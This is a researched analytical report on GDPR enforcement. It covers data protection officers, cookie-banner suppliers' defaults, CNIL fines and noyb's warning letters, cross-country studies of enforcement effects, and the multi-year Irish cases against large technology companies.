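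### Do regulators look behind the appointment?

Edelman's theory also requires regulators to accept the structures that companies create. The GDPR makes part of this step unnecessary because lawmakers wrote the structures into it. An American employer had to persuade a court that its anti-discrimination office was evidence of compliance, whereas a European company that appoints a DPO is doing what Article 37 requires. The remaining question is whether regulators check that the officer can do the job.

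Ten of the authorities in the EDPB's review had already enforced the rules on DPOs before the review began. Belgium's regulator issued eight decisions between April 2020 and August 2023 on matters including conflicts of interest, lack of support and failure to involve the DPO. Poland's regulator fined an organisation partly because it had left its DPO out of its processing operations. These cases contradict a strict version of the theory, because the organisations had the required officer and still faced sanctions.

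Much of the other enforcement concerned whether an organisation had appointed a data protection officer (DPO) at all. France's regulator ordered 22 municipalities to appoint one in May 2022, and Portugal's regulator fined public bodies that had none. A municipality can comply with such an order by giving the title to an employee who has no time for the work. The Dutch regulator mostly treated a DPO's weak position as a secondary finding or an aggravating factor in cases about other matters.

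Regulators also relied heavily on what organisations told them. In the 2023 review, a few authorities based their view on formal investigations, but most used questionnaires completed by the organisations or their DPOs. Ten authorities had a positive impression, and four judged awareness and compliance to be low. The EDPB's announcement, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), called the results "encouraging" but said that too many DPOs still lacked the necessary means or independence. Symbolic compliance is therefore a real risk in Europe, although the evidence does not show that regulators generally mistake appointing a DPO for compliance.

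### How software vendors set the defaults

Many website owners leave the details of compliance to a consent management platform (CMP), so its default settings matter a great deal. For *On dark patterns and manipulation of website publishers by CMPs* (2022), Toth, Bielova and Roca studied the setup process from the owner's side. In 2021, they installed ten services from five companies on empty websites and accepted the suggested settings. The sites had no trackers, so they did not need a consent banner.

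Six of the ten default cookie banners made the accept button more prominent than the reject button. Another, from OneTrust's CookiePro brand, showed no reject button by default. Only one CookiePro service gave both buttons the same font, colour and size on the first screen, and its second screen put "Allow All" at the top and "Reject All" at the bottom. A website owner who trusted the supplier's judgement could therefore end up with a banner that probably broke the law, and the owner rather than the supplier would normally be responsible.

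Defaults also determined how many companies could receive a visitor's data. Quantcast's free service listed 751 advertising companies, the industry's entire register at the time. Owners could add another 641 from Google's list with one click but had to remove unwanted companies manually. One free CookiePro service did not let owners change the list at all. A visitor who clicked "accept" on an otherwise empty site would have agreed to share data with hundreds of companies that the site did not use. Seven of the ten services avoided this problem in their standard setup:

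- The six services from Cookiebot, Cookie Script and Crownpeak listed only companies that a scan had found or the owner had added.
- CookiePro's paid Standard service did the same.

Quantcast did well on one measure and badly on another. It supplied most of the compliant banners in Nouwens and colleagues' 2019 sample, but their test did not require a banner's list of companies to be short.

Consent management platforms (CMPs) can also create demand for their products through the website scanners they offer. CookiePro's scanner rated an empty website "High Risk" because it had no privacy notice, cookie notice or banner. It also warned about cookies, although the site had none, and suggested paid plans. Cookie Script's scanner found no cookies on the same site but still prompted the owner to "Add cookie compliance". A small business without legal training would struggle to recognise that it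 could ignore these warnings.

Owners who do need a scanner may not get one that runs often enough. When an owner adds a new tracker, the banner's list stays out of date until the next scan or until someone updates it. Cookiebot's free plan scanned once a month, and daily scans cost €62 a month on top of the paid plan. Outdated lists may be one reason Tang and colleagues later found unlisted cookies on most sites.

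Vendors have mixed incentives because they sell the same customers both protection from fines and higher consent rates. Crownpeak advertised its product as "Made for Marketers" and contrasted it with competitors' products made for compliance. CookiePro offered to test which of two banners produced more consent. Some vendors also had an interest in the data. In January 2021, Quantcast's free banner set a tracking cookie before the visitor had made a choice. An update in March delayed the cookie until the visitor consented, which was an improvement but also showed that Quantcast could change what ran on its customers' sites without asking them.

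The study covered only ten services as they were in 2021, and it measured their defaults rather than what website owners eventually published. OneTrust and LiveRamp refused to provide products for it. In archived web pages from 2024, Dimova and colleagues found a reject option on 55% of Cookiebot's banners and 49% of OneTrust's, compared with 27% of banners that did not come from a CMP. They nonetheless attribute most of the improvement over time to website owners rather than to CMPs. The vendors had not made a reject button standard for every customer, although they could have done so.

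### Privacy teams and AI governance

Many people who handle GDPR compliance are now candidates for AI compliance work. In January 2024, the European Data Protection Board noted that some data protection officers were taking on new roles under the EU's recent digital laws, and it recommended training on AI legislation where relevant to their work. The International Association of Privacy Professionals now offers material on AI governance law as well as privacy.

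Data protection officers (DPOs) know how to document a system, question its purpose and deal with a regulator, all of which is useful for AI compliance. But testing whether hiring software disadvantages women requires statistics and access to the model. In the EDPB's review, 64% of DPOs had experience with the laws of their industry and 39% with information security. The review did not measure machine learning skills, but many DPOs would probably need help from technical colleagues because their background is mainly legal.

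DPOs may also lack time. In the median country, about a quarter of respondents said their DPO received more than 32 hours of training a year, but most DPOs received 24 hours or less. The EDPB warned that training on the AI Act and four other new digital laws could alone take more time than many DPOs get. If an employer gives AI duties to a part-time DPO without adding staff, the DPO is likely to do both jobs less well.

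In X-Fab Dresden (February 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a data protection officer (DPO) may have a conflict of interest if another role involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. A DPO who also approves AI projects could easily be in that position, because many of those projects use personal data. The company can avoid the conflict by having the DPO advise and another manager decide, but that manager can ignore the advice.

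### What would persuade management?

Privacy professionals doubt that their presence is enough to ensure compliance. In noyb's *DPO survey* (2024), which covered more than 1,000 of them, 74% said that authorities would find "relevant violations" if they inspected an average company, and 70% believed that authorities need to issue clear decisions and enforce the law to ensure compliance. The respondents have some interest in this answer, since a credible threat of fines strengthens their position inside the company, but they also see how managers react to warnings without that threat.

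They also want less room for interpretation. In noyb's 2025 survey, 91% favoured an official list of prohibited data uses, and 83% favoured a list of standard uses that are clearly allowed. noyb compares the first list to the AI Act's bans, and most respondents at controllers did not think it would restrict their organisations too much. Such a list would address the first step in Edelman's theory, because a company has less scope to redefine a rule that names the forbidden practice. It would also let a DPO tell management that a project is illegal, instead of presenting it as a risk that management may choose to accept.

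## Which enforcement actions changed what websites did?

Privacy professionals say that managers respond to a credible threat, and the evidence from cookie enforcement mostly supports them. Reject options spread on French websites after France's regulator, the CNIL, fined Google and Facebook at the end of 2021. Hundreds of sites across Europe also fixed their consent banners after noyb threatened them with complaints. The CNIL's published advice had less visible effect on French banners. Researchers who compare countries disagree about whether fines have any effect, and much of that disagreement comes from measuring enforcement and compliance differently.

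### France's campaign for easy refusal

According to the CNIL's *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023), the agency published new guidelines and a recommendation on 1 October 2020 and gave websites until 31 March 2021 to follow them. It then ran 125 online checks and issued 94 orders to comply, in three waves between May and December 2021. It closed these cases after the websites fixed the problems.

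The CNIL went straight to sanctions against the largest companies, because those companies knew the rules and had the means to follow them. It had already fined Google €100 million over cookies in December 2020. In February 2021, Computer Weekly reports, it told Google that refusing cookies must be as easy as accepting them. On 31 December 2021 it fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. Facebook users had to click a button labelled "accept cookies" before they could refuse them. Both companies had three months to make refusing as simple as accepting or face a penalty of €100,000 a day, according to DW's *France fines Google, Facebook over cookies*.

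Jurist's *France watchdog fines Google, Facebook €210M for cookie usage* (2022) reports that the CNIL noted that users rarely go past a cookie banner's first window. The CNIL could act alone, even though both companies run their European business from Ireland, because the GDPR's one-stop shop does not cover the ePrivacy rules on cookies.

Google told Fortune that it would make further changes in response to the CNIL's decision (*France cracks down on dark patterns*, 2022). On 21 April 2022 it announced a new banner, which it introduced across the EU. Meta, Facebook's parent company, made similar changes outside France. The CNIL's order protected only users in France, so both companies did more than it required, perhaps because a single European design is cheaper to maintain and safer if other regulators follow.

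Other French websites also added reject options. Dimova and colleagues found that 16.08% more had one in March 2022, and a further 21.69% had one by September. They suggest that some owners acted on the ruling straight away and others waited until Google announced its redesign. They found no similar increase after the CNIL's recommendation or after the grace period ended.

The French figures come from only 81 websites, and the paper is unclear about what the percentages are shares of. If they were shares of all 81 sites, about 31 sites would have added a reject option in nine months. Since France reached 42% in 2024, it would then have started 2022 with reject options on at most about 4% of banners, which is hard to reconcile with France's six-year average of 23.5%. So the percentages probably describe growth from a smaller base, and the number of sites that changed may be well below 31.

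### How much of the change came from the fines?

The timing is good evidence that the fines mattered, but noyb was also pursuing websites during 2022, and Google's new banner gave other sites a model to copy. Across all the countries Dimova and colleagues studied, reject options grew by 7.5% during 2022 and by 8.82% between December 2023 and September 2024, when there was no comparable fine. The researchers suggest that EU guidelines from October 2023 may help explain the later rise, but those guidelines cover which technologies need consent, not how a banner should look.

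The finding that the CNIL's earlier steps had no effect is also less certain than it sounds. Dimova and colleagues date the recommendation to January 2020, nine months before the CNIL published the final version. Their test at the end of the grace period is more useful, but the CNIL concentrated its checks on the most popular websites, and their sample of 81 French sites probably includes few of those that received its 94 orders.

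The regulator's own data suggest that something did change on popular sites. The CNIL counted the third-party cookies that the 1,000 most popular websites in France set before visitors had made any choice:

| Share of sites | January 2021 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| More than six third-party cookies | 24% | 12% |
| No third-party cookies | 20% | 29% |

These counts cover the end of the grace period, the orders and the fines together, so they can't show which step worked. The CNIL was also evaluating its own campaign and had no comparison group. But the share of heavy trackers halved in 19 months, so the campaign probably did more than add new buttons.

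### Warning letters from noyb

noyb, as a private group, has no power to fine anyone. On 31 May 2021 it sent more than 500 companies a draft complaint about their banners and gave them a month to fix the faults before it went to the authorities. noyb (2021) reports that companies fixed 42% of all the violations within 30 days. Dimova and colleagues describe this as 42% of the sites, but the figure counts individual violations. Most companies fixed some faults and left others, and 82% were still breaking at least one rule. noyb filed 422 formal complaints with ten authorities.

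Companies were much more willing to fix some faults than others:

| Fault | Share of companies with the fault that fixed it |
|---|---|
| Pre-ticked boxes | 68% |
| Misleading button colours | 46% |
| No reject option | 42% |
| Tracking without consent on the basis of "legitimate interest" | 22% |
| No easy way to withdraw consent | 18% |

Legal clarity probably explains part of this pattern. The Planet49 ruling had settled the question of pre-ticked boxes, while some companies told noyb that they wanted a clear ruling from the authorities before complying. Cost probably explains some of the rest. The GDPR states plainly that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, yet few companies added the permanent icon noyb asked for, which would remind every visitor that they could withdraw it.

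Companies also worried that they would lose out if competitors ignored the rules. That gives regulators a reason to act against many firms in a market at once, since a company gives up less when its rivals have to make the same change.

noyb had reviewed another 36 large sites by hand, including Amazon, Twitter, Google and Facebook, and none agreed to fix their banners. A few months later, the CNIL's fines got Google and Facebook to change theirs. A warning from a private group was evidently enough for many medium-sized companies, but not for those with the most advertising revenue and the best lawyers.

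noyb repeated its scan in October 2022, and this time it could compare sites it had warned with sites it had not. noyb's *Where did all the “reject” buttons come from?!* (2022) covers 1,631 websites that used OneTrust's banner software at both dates and had broken the rules in March 2021. Of the 1,377 that had no reject button at the start, 574 had added one. Overall, 56% of the sites had improved in some way.

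Of the 1,148 sites that noyb had never contacted, 543 (47%) had improved. The overall rate implies that about 370 of the 483 warned sites (77%) had improved. The gap of 30 percentage points is only a rough estimate of the letters' effect, because noyb had chosen the most visited sites for its letters, and those sites may have been quicker to change anyway.

noyb attributes the improvement at the other sites to deterrence. Some of it probably was, but the CNIL's fines fell in the same period, and noyb also reports that banner suppliers changed their default settings. Few of the uncontacted sites complied in full: only 78 did so, about 7%. More than half of the sites in the original scan were also missing from the second one, often because they had changed supplier or moved to a version that noyb's software could not detect.

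Dimova and colleagues found a similar trend in independent data. The share of OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33.33% in March 2021 to 47.47% in December 2022. No authority had decided any of the August 2021 complaints by the time of noyb's second scan, so the websites that changed were responding to the prospect of a decision.

### The Belgian case against IAB Europe

Most cookie enforcement targets individual websites, but the Belgian regulator pursued IAB Europe, the advertising industry's trade body, which runs the Transparency and Consent Framework. Banners that use the framework record each visitor's choice in a common format and pass it to advertising companies. In February 2022 the regulator fined IAB Europe €250,000 and gave it two months to present a plan for bringing the framework into line with the GDPR.

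IAB Europe argued that it only supplied a standard and was not a controller, so the GDPR's main duties did not apply to it. In March 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that IAB Europe was a joint controller, because it influenced why and how others handled the record of consent. Nouwens and colleagues explain that an organisation can be a joint controller even if it never has access to the data.

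A case like this could reach many websites at once. In the 2025 study by Nouwens and colleagues, about 13,000 banners, or 11.7% of those supplied by CMPs, used the framework. A regulator would need decades to take each of those websites to court separately.

There is little evidence so far that the case changed what visitors experience. Neither Nouwens and colleagues nor Dimova and colleagues measured the case's effect. The dispute was mainly about who is responsible for the system, and the outcome does not require website owners to add a button or remove a tracker. The case may help regulators in later cases, because they can now use the same reasoning against other suppliers that shape how websites collect consent.

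### The CNIL's fines since 2025

As reject buttons became more common, the CNIL's cases moved on to less obvious breaches. On 1 September 2025, it fined the online clothing retailer Shein €150 million. According to the CNIL's *Cookies placed without consent* (2025), Shein's banner had a "Reject all" button, but after visitors clicked it, the site set new cookies and kept reading old ones. The site also set advertising cookies as soon as visitors arrived.

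On the same day, the CNIL fined Google €325 million. *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails* (CNIL, 2025) explains that part of the case concerned advertisements that looked like emails in Gmail, and the rest concerned the cookie choices people faced when opening a Google account. Until October 2023, refusing personalised advertising there was harder than accepting it, so Google kept this kind of imbalance for about a year and a half after fixing its general banner in 2022. The CNIL called Google negligent because it had already fined the company over cookies in 2020 and 2021.

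Smaller companies have also received fines. PPC Land's *cnil fines vanity fair publisher eu750 000 for cookie violations* reports a penalty against the publisher of vanityfair.fr, and CNIL's *Cookies and mobile application* describes a case against the retailer Fnac Darty. Fnac's app used a tracker that recorded browsing history to recommend products and train its recommendation algorithm. According to Rijo (2026), in *CNIL fines Fnac €7m after its app tracked users who refused consent*, the app had 37,400 users a day and kept sending data after users refused consent. The company had a month to comply or face a penalty of €10,000 a day.

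| Company | Start of the case | Fine | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Complaint, August 2022 | September 2025 | €325 million |
| Shein | Inspection, August 2023 | September 2025 | €150 million |
| Vanity Fair's publisher | Complaint, December 2019 | November 2025 | €750,000 |
| Fnac Darty | Inspection, March 2024 | October 2026 | €7 million |

All four cases took at least two years, even though the CNIL could act without another country's regulator taking the lead. But Shein and Google made some changes long before they were fined. Shein changed its website during the proceedings, so the CNIL saw no need to order it to comply. In October 2023, after the inspections had begun and almost two years before the decision, Google made personalised advertising as easy to refuse as to accept. The inspection may therefore affect the company under investigation more than the fine does, in which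 case the fine mainly serves to warn other companies.

It is too early to say whether the recent fines have had that wider effect. Dimova and colleagues' data end in September 2024. CNIL's *Cookie regulation* (2025) reports that compliance is improving but that more sites now make access conditional on accepting cookies. Shein called its fine "completely disproportionate" and said it would appeal, according to The Brussels Times' *French watchdog fines Google and Shein for cookie law violations*.

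The CNIL also uses methods that take fewer resources than large fines. In December 2024 it ordered several publishers to redesign misleading banners within a month (CNIL, *Dark Patterns in Cookie Banners*, 2024). The faults it named included a refusal link hidden in a paragraph of text and an accept option that appeared several times when the reject option appeared once. It has also had a simplified procedure since 2022 for cases without legal difficulties. In November 2026 it announced that it had issued 38 sanctions under that procedure since June, although the procedure is not limited to cookies.

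### Do countries with more enforcement have better banners?

Individual cases can show that one action changed some websites, but not whether active regulators generally achieve more. Two studies tested this by comparing countries, and their findings appear to contradict each other.

Dimova and colleagues compared 23 countries and found 287 cases about cookies in GDPRhub, noyb's public database of decisions. The share of banners with a reject option correlated more strongly with whether the regulator had published guidance (0.62) than with the number of cases (0.42).

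In the paper's country table, an average of 38% of banners had a reject option in September 2024 in the 13 countries with guidance. The average was 24% in the other ten countries.

Nouwens and colleagues used regression to estimate how much each of four factors contributed to compliance, holding the others constant: the consent management platform (CMP) that supplied the banner, the website's popularity, whether the country's regulator had published guidance, and whether it had ever imposed a fine. Guidance raised compliance by 2.8 percentage points, and fines had no statistically significant effect. The choice of CMP explained 17.8% of the variation in compliance between sites, compared with 0.8% for guidance and 0.1% for popularity.

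| | Dimova and colleagues | Nouwens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 23 | 31 |
| Measure of compliance | Reject option on any screen | Full test of minimal compliance on the first screen |
| Measure of enforcement | Number of cookie cases | Any fine, yes or no |
| Result for enforcement | Correlation of 0.42 | No significant effect |
| Result for guidance | Correlation of 0.62 | 2.8 points higher |
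| View of CMPs | Little influence on improvement | Strongest predictor of compliance |

### How both results can arise

The two studies tested different kinds of enforcement. Many of the cases that Dimova and colleagues counted ended without a fine. The paper lists no fines in Denmark, Austria or Germany, although Denmark had 15 cases and the highest share of reject options. Orders, warnings and published decisions could therefore improve banners even if fines had no additional effect.

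The yes-or-no measure of whether a regulator has ever imposed a fine also treats France and Greece alike, although Dimova and colleagues list €645 million in cookie fines for France and €440,000 for Greece. It doesn't account for when a fine was imposed or how much attention it received. Nouwens and colleagues point this out, add that no complete list of fines exists, and warn readers not to treat their result as proof that fines are ineffective.

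Both studies compare few countries. With 23, chance alone can produce a fairly strong correlation. The correlation of 0.42 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.71, so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent. Without Spain, which had by far the most cases, the correlation is still 0.41 but is no longer statistically significant by the usual standard. The result for guidance is more robust, with an interval of about 0.28 to 0.82.

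The regression covers about 270,000 websites, but guidance and fines vary only between countries. All the French sites in the sample, for example, share one regulator. The study therefore has only 31 examples of what regulators achieve, barely more than Dimova and colleagues had, so its very small margin of error for the effect of guidance is misleading.

Guidance and fines also tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Nouwens and colleagues identify 17 countries where regulators had issued guidance and imposed fines. On average, about 18% of banners in those countries were minimally compliant, compared with 11% in the other 14. The ten countries with the highest rates were all among the 17, except Slovakia. Before any statistical adjustment, the pattern is much the same as in Dimova and colleagues' data.

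Adjusting for CMPs may hide part of a regulator's influence. If guidance persuades a website owner to switch to a better banner supplier, the regression counts the improvement as an effect of the supplier. The 2.8 points then include only the regulator's effect among sites with the same supplier.

### Websites without a banner

The regression also appears to include websites that had no banner to assess, judging by its degrees of freedom. In a simple regression, the degrees of freedom equal the number of observations minus the number of estimated values. The test of guidance estimated two values and had 270,367 degrees of freedom, so it used 270,369 observations.

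The researchers tried to visit 270,369 websites. Only 254,148 loaded, and only 169,901 had a banner. The other 100,468 sites, 37% of the total, seem to have been counted as non-compliant, even though some may not have needed consent and others never loaded.

Comparing websites that use a consent management platform (CMP) with all websites that don't, including those with no banner, would make CMPs look more effective than they are. Suppose ten websites don't use a CMP. Five have made their own banner, and one of those banners is compliant. The compliance rate is 20% among the banners but 10% among all ten sites. If 20% of CMP banners are also compliant, CMPs would appear to double compliance even though their banners are no better than the home-made ones.

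The same choice probably makes guidance look less effective than it is. If every country had the same share of sites with a banner, an effect of 2.8 points among all the sites would be about 4.5 points among those with a banner, which is still small. But that share ranges from 41% in Estonia to 78% in Germany, so the size of the distortion is uncertain.

### Effects that cross borders

Comparisons between countries will miss the effect of a fine that changes websites everywhere. Google responded to a French decision by introducing its new banner across the EU, so users in Bulgaria benefited too. The more the decision changed websites abroad, the less France differed from countries with passive regulators.

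Enforcement in other countries may have influenced Slovak websites, as Dimova and colleagues suggest. They list no cookie cases or guidance in Slovakia, yet 43% of Slovak banners had a reject option, and Nouwens and colleagues rank the country second for minimal compliance. However, Slovenia also had no cases or guidance and came near the bottom in both studies, so enforcement in one country does not always influence websites in another.

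One of Dimova's co-authors, Vincent Toubiana, works at the CNIL, and the paper attributes much of the change in 2022 to the CNIL's fines. His affiliation is a reason to read that interpretation with care, but it doesn't undermine the measurements, which come from public web archives. The correlation with guidance also doesn't depend on France alone.

The two studies suggest that banners are better in countries with active regulators, and that guidance is more consistently linked with compliance than fines are. Neither study can show that guidance works without the threat of a penalty, because most countries that published guidance also brought cases. The claim that fines have no effect is even weaker, because it relies on a coarse measure and conflicts with what happened in France in 2022.

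### Are banner suppliers a better target?

Researchers disagree about CMPs partly because they asked different questions. Nouwens and colleagues asked which websites had compliant banners in 2024, and found that the banner's supplier was a good predictor. Among websites using Shopify's banner, which comes with its online shop software, 65% were compliant. The rate was 41% for OneTrust, 17% for Usercentrics and 8% for CookieYes.

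Dimova and colleagues credited the improvement since 2018 to website owners rather than suppliers, partly because banners with and without a CMP improved at similar times. noyb's report that suppliers changed their defaults is evidence for crediting suppliers, although noyb did not publish figures on the defaults.

Suppliers can therefore strongly influence compliance without having done much to raise it. Some of the difference between them may also come from their customers, since website owners who care about privacy may choose stricter products. But suppliers could do more. Usercentrics, CookieYes and OneTrust provide a quarter of the banners in Nouwens and colleagues' data. If they made all of those banners minimally compliant, the overall rate would rise from 15% to about 35%, even if no other website changed anything.

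This is a strong argument for acting against suppliers as well as websites. Nouwens and colleagues suggest that regulators could treat some consent management platforms (CMPs) as joint controllers, as in the IAB Europe case. A CMP that is only a processor must still warn its customers when their instructions appear illegal. For free banner code that anyone can copy, a regulator could announce that it will treat the use of a known bad template as a reason to inspect a site.

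### What the effective actions had in common

The actions that visibly changed websites had several features in common, which the less effective ones had only in part.

| Action | What it demanded | Deadline | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNIL recommendation, 2020 | Refusal as easy as acceptance | Six months without sanctions under the new rules | No jump in French reject options |
| CNIL fines on Google and Facebook, 2021 | Refusal as easy as acceptance | Three months, then €100,000 a day | New banners across the EU and more reject options on French sites |
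| noyb's letters, 2021 | Correction of listed faults in the banner | About a month | 42% of violations fixed |
| IAB Europe decision, 2022 | A lawful consent framework | Two months to present a plan | No measured change on websites |

The CNIL and noyb told companies which specific part of the banner to change. A website owner can add a reject button in an afternoon, while a demand for "freely given" consent leaves them to work out what to change. But specificity was not enough by itself, because the CNIL's recommendation covered much the same changes as its fines and had less visible effect.

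The breaches noyb pursued were visible to outsiders, so it could scan thousands of websites with its own software and check later whether they had changed. Companies knew this and had little hope of escaping notice. It is harder to detect when a website ignores users' refusals, and it took inspections to establish this at Shein and Fnac. An inadequate impact assessment is harder still to find. Enforcement that relies on outside checks will therefore tend to improve the visible parts of compliance first.

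The fines on Google and Facebook, both prominent targets, made news across Europe, and Google's redesign showed other websites what an acceptable banner looked like. The 94 orders the CNIL sent in 2021 led the sites that received them to make fixes, but there is no sign that they influenced other sites in the same way.

Short deadlines, 30 days from noyb and three months from the CNIL, forced companies to decide quickly. The daily penalty was small for Google and would have added up to €36.5 million over a year. It probably mattered mainly because it kept the case open until the company complied.

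Most websites that changed had received neither a fine nor a letter. They had reason to think they might be next, because noyb had announced plans to check up to 10,000 sites and the CNIL was sending out orders in waves. The threat has to stay credible, because a company that sees complaints remain undecided for years may conclude that it can safely wait.

These features come from a handful of cases, and several of them occurred together, so we cannot tell from the evidence which mattered most. They also describe what works when a company loses little by complying. Companies readily gave up pre-ticked boxes, but far fewer made consent easy to withdraw, even though noyb identified that fault just as clearly in its letters and set the same deadline. A regulator that wants a company to give up something valuable will probably need a larger penalty or repeated inspections, as Google's three cookie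 fines in five years suggest.

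## Why did cases against the largest technology companies take years?

The GDPR's one-stop shop normally sends cross-border cases against Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn to Ireland, where these companies have their main EU establishment. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has taken up to six and a half years to decide such cases, and the companies have challenged nearly all of its decisions in court. By September 2026, it had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines on all organisations and collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). France's regulator could fine Google and Facebook over cookies without waiting for other regulators because it acted under France's ePrivacy rules rather than the GDPR.

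### How a case moves from complaint to court

A disputed cross-border case goes through six stages:

1. A person or non-profit group complains to a DPA, usually in their own country, and that DPA passes the complaint to the lead authority. The lead authority can also open an inquiry on its own initiative.
2. The lead authority investigates and hears the company's arguments.
3. It sends a draft decision to the other DPAs concerned, which have four weeks to object. If it revises the draft, they have another two weeks.
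4. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the dispute. The national DPAs vote, and a two-thirds majority must agree within a month, or two months in complex cases. After that, a simple majority is enough.
5. The lead authority has one month to issue a final decision that follows the EDPB's ruling.
6. The company can appeal in the national courts. In Ireland it has 28 days to do so.

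The GDPR sets no fixed deadline for the investigation, which is normally the longest stage before a case reaches court. The EDPB's vote and the final decision should together take no more than about three and a half months.

### The complaints about advertising on Facebook and Instagram

Meta uses data about what people do on Facebook and Instagram to choose the advertisements they see. It needed one of the GDPR's six legal bases for this. One of them, consent, would have let users refuse. Shortly before the law took effect, Meta instead changed its terms of service and argued that personalised advertising was part of the service it owed users under their contract. The contract basis normally covers uses such as an online shop giving a customer's address to the postal service, as noyb's *Meta prohibited from use of personal data for advertising* (2023) explains.

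noyb complained on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, on behalf of an Austrian and a Belgian user. The authorities in those countries transferred the complaints to Ireland, according to EIP's *The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) publishes its decision*.

In a 2021 draft, the Irish regulator accepted Meta's contract argument. It found only that Meta had not been open enough with users, and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million. Other DPAs objected that this approach "reduces the GDPR to a pro forma instrument" (quoted in Zhou, 2025, *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*). If Meta could avoid asking for consent by adding a clause to its terms, any other company could do the same.

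The EDPB sided with the objectors in December 2022. It found that Meta could not rely on a contract for this kind of advertising and told the Irish regulator to raise the fines, according to the regulator's statement in the Irish Examiner's *Data Protection Commission fines Facebook-parent company Meta €390m*. The final decision, dated 31 December 2022, fined Meta €390 million and gave it three months to comply.

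Meta still did not ask for consent. In April 2023 it switched to another legal basis, "legitimate interests", under which users had to object if they did not want personalised advertising. That July, in a separate case from Germany, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that users "cannot reasonably expect" a social network to personalise advertising without their consent.

Norway's regulator then used an emergency procedure that lets any DPA act temporarily in its own country, and asked the EDPB for a lasting ban across Europe. The EDPB agreed in October 2023, and the Data Protection Commission (2023) served Meta with an enforcement notice. In November, Meta began to let European users choose between accepting personalised advertising and paying for a version without ads, which cost €9.99 a month on the web.

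Users therefore waited five and a half years for a choice, and it was not the free yes-or-no option noyb wanted. A year later Meta cut the price and added a free version with less personalised advertising. By then the European Commission was also pursuing Meta under the Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest online platforms, so the GDPR complaints were only partly responsible for these changes. Meta's appeal against the €390 million fine was still pending in April 2026.

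### How much have companies paid?

Under Irish law, a company does not have to pay a fine until a court confirms it, and an appeal delays confirmation. The Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, a public list of every penalty and its status, shows how this process differs between large and small organisations. The totals below run to 20 April 2026.

| Organisation | Fines | Paid so far | Share paid |
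|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and Twitter | €4.03 billion | €17.45 million | 0.4% |
| All others | €3.3 million | €2.6 million | 79% |

The second group, which includes banks, councils, universities and health services, paid 19 of its 22 fines, perhaps because an appeal would often have cost more than the fine. The technology companies challenged 13 of the 15 decisions against them, as The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026) reports. The two they did not challenge carried some of the smallest fines, €17 million for Meta and €450,000 for Twitter.

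An appeal can save money even if the company loses. A company that expects to pay €390 million in five years needs to set aside only about €306 million today, assuming it earns 5% a year and owes no interest on the fine. It may also be able to keep profiting from the disputed practice during the appeal.

Ireland imposed €3.5 billion of the €5.88 billion in GDPR fines that the law firm DLA Piper counted across Europe by January 2025. Luxembourg was second with €746 million, almost all of it from one fine on Amazon.

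Most complaints never lead to a fine. noyb calculated from the EDPB's figures that an average of 1.3% of cases before European DPAs led to one between 2018 and 2023. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) states that the Irish regulator concluded 11,734 cases in 2025 and lists four fines that year, or about one for every 2,900 cases. Many disputes end when an organisation answers a request or corrects a mistake, so this ratio doesn't measure leniency. Still, a typical company has little reason to expect a fine from any single complaint.

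### What have the courts decided so far?

The courts have spent much of their time deciding who may sue, and where. The Irish regulator fined WhatsApp, which Meta owns, €225 million in August 2021 after the EDPB had settled a dispute among the DPAs. WhatsApp appealed in Ireland and also sued the EDPB in the EU's General Court, which refused to hear the case. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026) reversed that refusal in February 2026, four and a half years after the fine, and sent the case back without deciding whether WhatsApp's challenge should succeed.

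Other companies can now use the same route. The National Law Review's *EDPB Binding Decisions Can Be Challenged Directly by Organizations Before EU Courts* (2026) explains that organisations can challenge an EDPB decision directly when a national authority bases its own decision on it. A company can therefore contest one fine in two court systems. This may improve scrutiny of the EDPB, which has great power over these cases, but it also gives companies another way to delay them.

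A French non-profit group complained about LinkedIn in 2018, and the case led to a €310 million fine in October 2024. In 2026 the courts were still dealing with preliminary issues, and Ireland's Supreme Court had agreed to hear an appeal on them, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026).

The Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into Google's handling of location data in February 2020, after complaints from consumer groups, and fined the company €403 million in September 2026. The fine covers conduct between May 2018 and February 2020, all of it at least six years old by the time of the decision. Google challenged the fine within weeks, so the case has only just reached the courts (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026).

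TikTok's appeal against its €530 million GDPR fine could delay several others. In July 2026 Ireland's High Court referred four questions about Article 83, the GDPR's rules on setting fines, to the Court of Justice of the European Union (Digital Policy Alert, *High Court grants TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*). The Irish court will use the answers to decide the appeal (Newman, 2026, *TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court*), and judges in other cases about the size of a fine have a reason to wait for them.

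Such rulings can make later cases easier. *AI Act alignment will require lessons learned from GDPR, Irish regulator says* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Cian O'Brien, a deputy commissioner at the Irish regulator, named judgments from the EU's top court as one key to also enforcing the AI Act consistently. But the first companies to face a new law can use each unsettled point to prolong their case.

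### Was Ireland the bottleneck?

noyb's criticism goes beyond slowness. It accuses the Irish regulator of having taken Meta's side. By noyb's account, the two held ten confidential meetings in which the regulator accepted the contract argument, and the regulator then tried to influence European guidelines in Meta's favour. noyb also counted the 2022 ruling as the fourth in a row in which other authorities had overruled Ireland. Its founder, Max Schrems, noted that the €390 million would go to the Irish state, which Schrems blamed for four years of delay.

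noyb was a party to the case, so its account of the regulator's motives needs caution. The draft decision is harder to dispute. The Irish regulator would have let Meta continue its main advertising practice and pay less than a tenth of the eventual fine.

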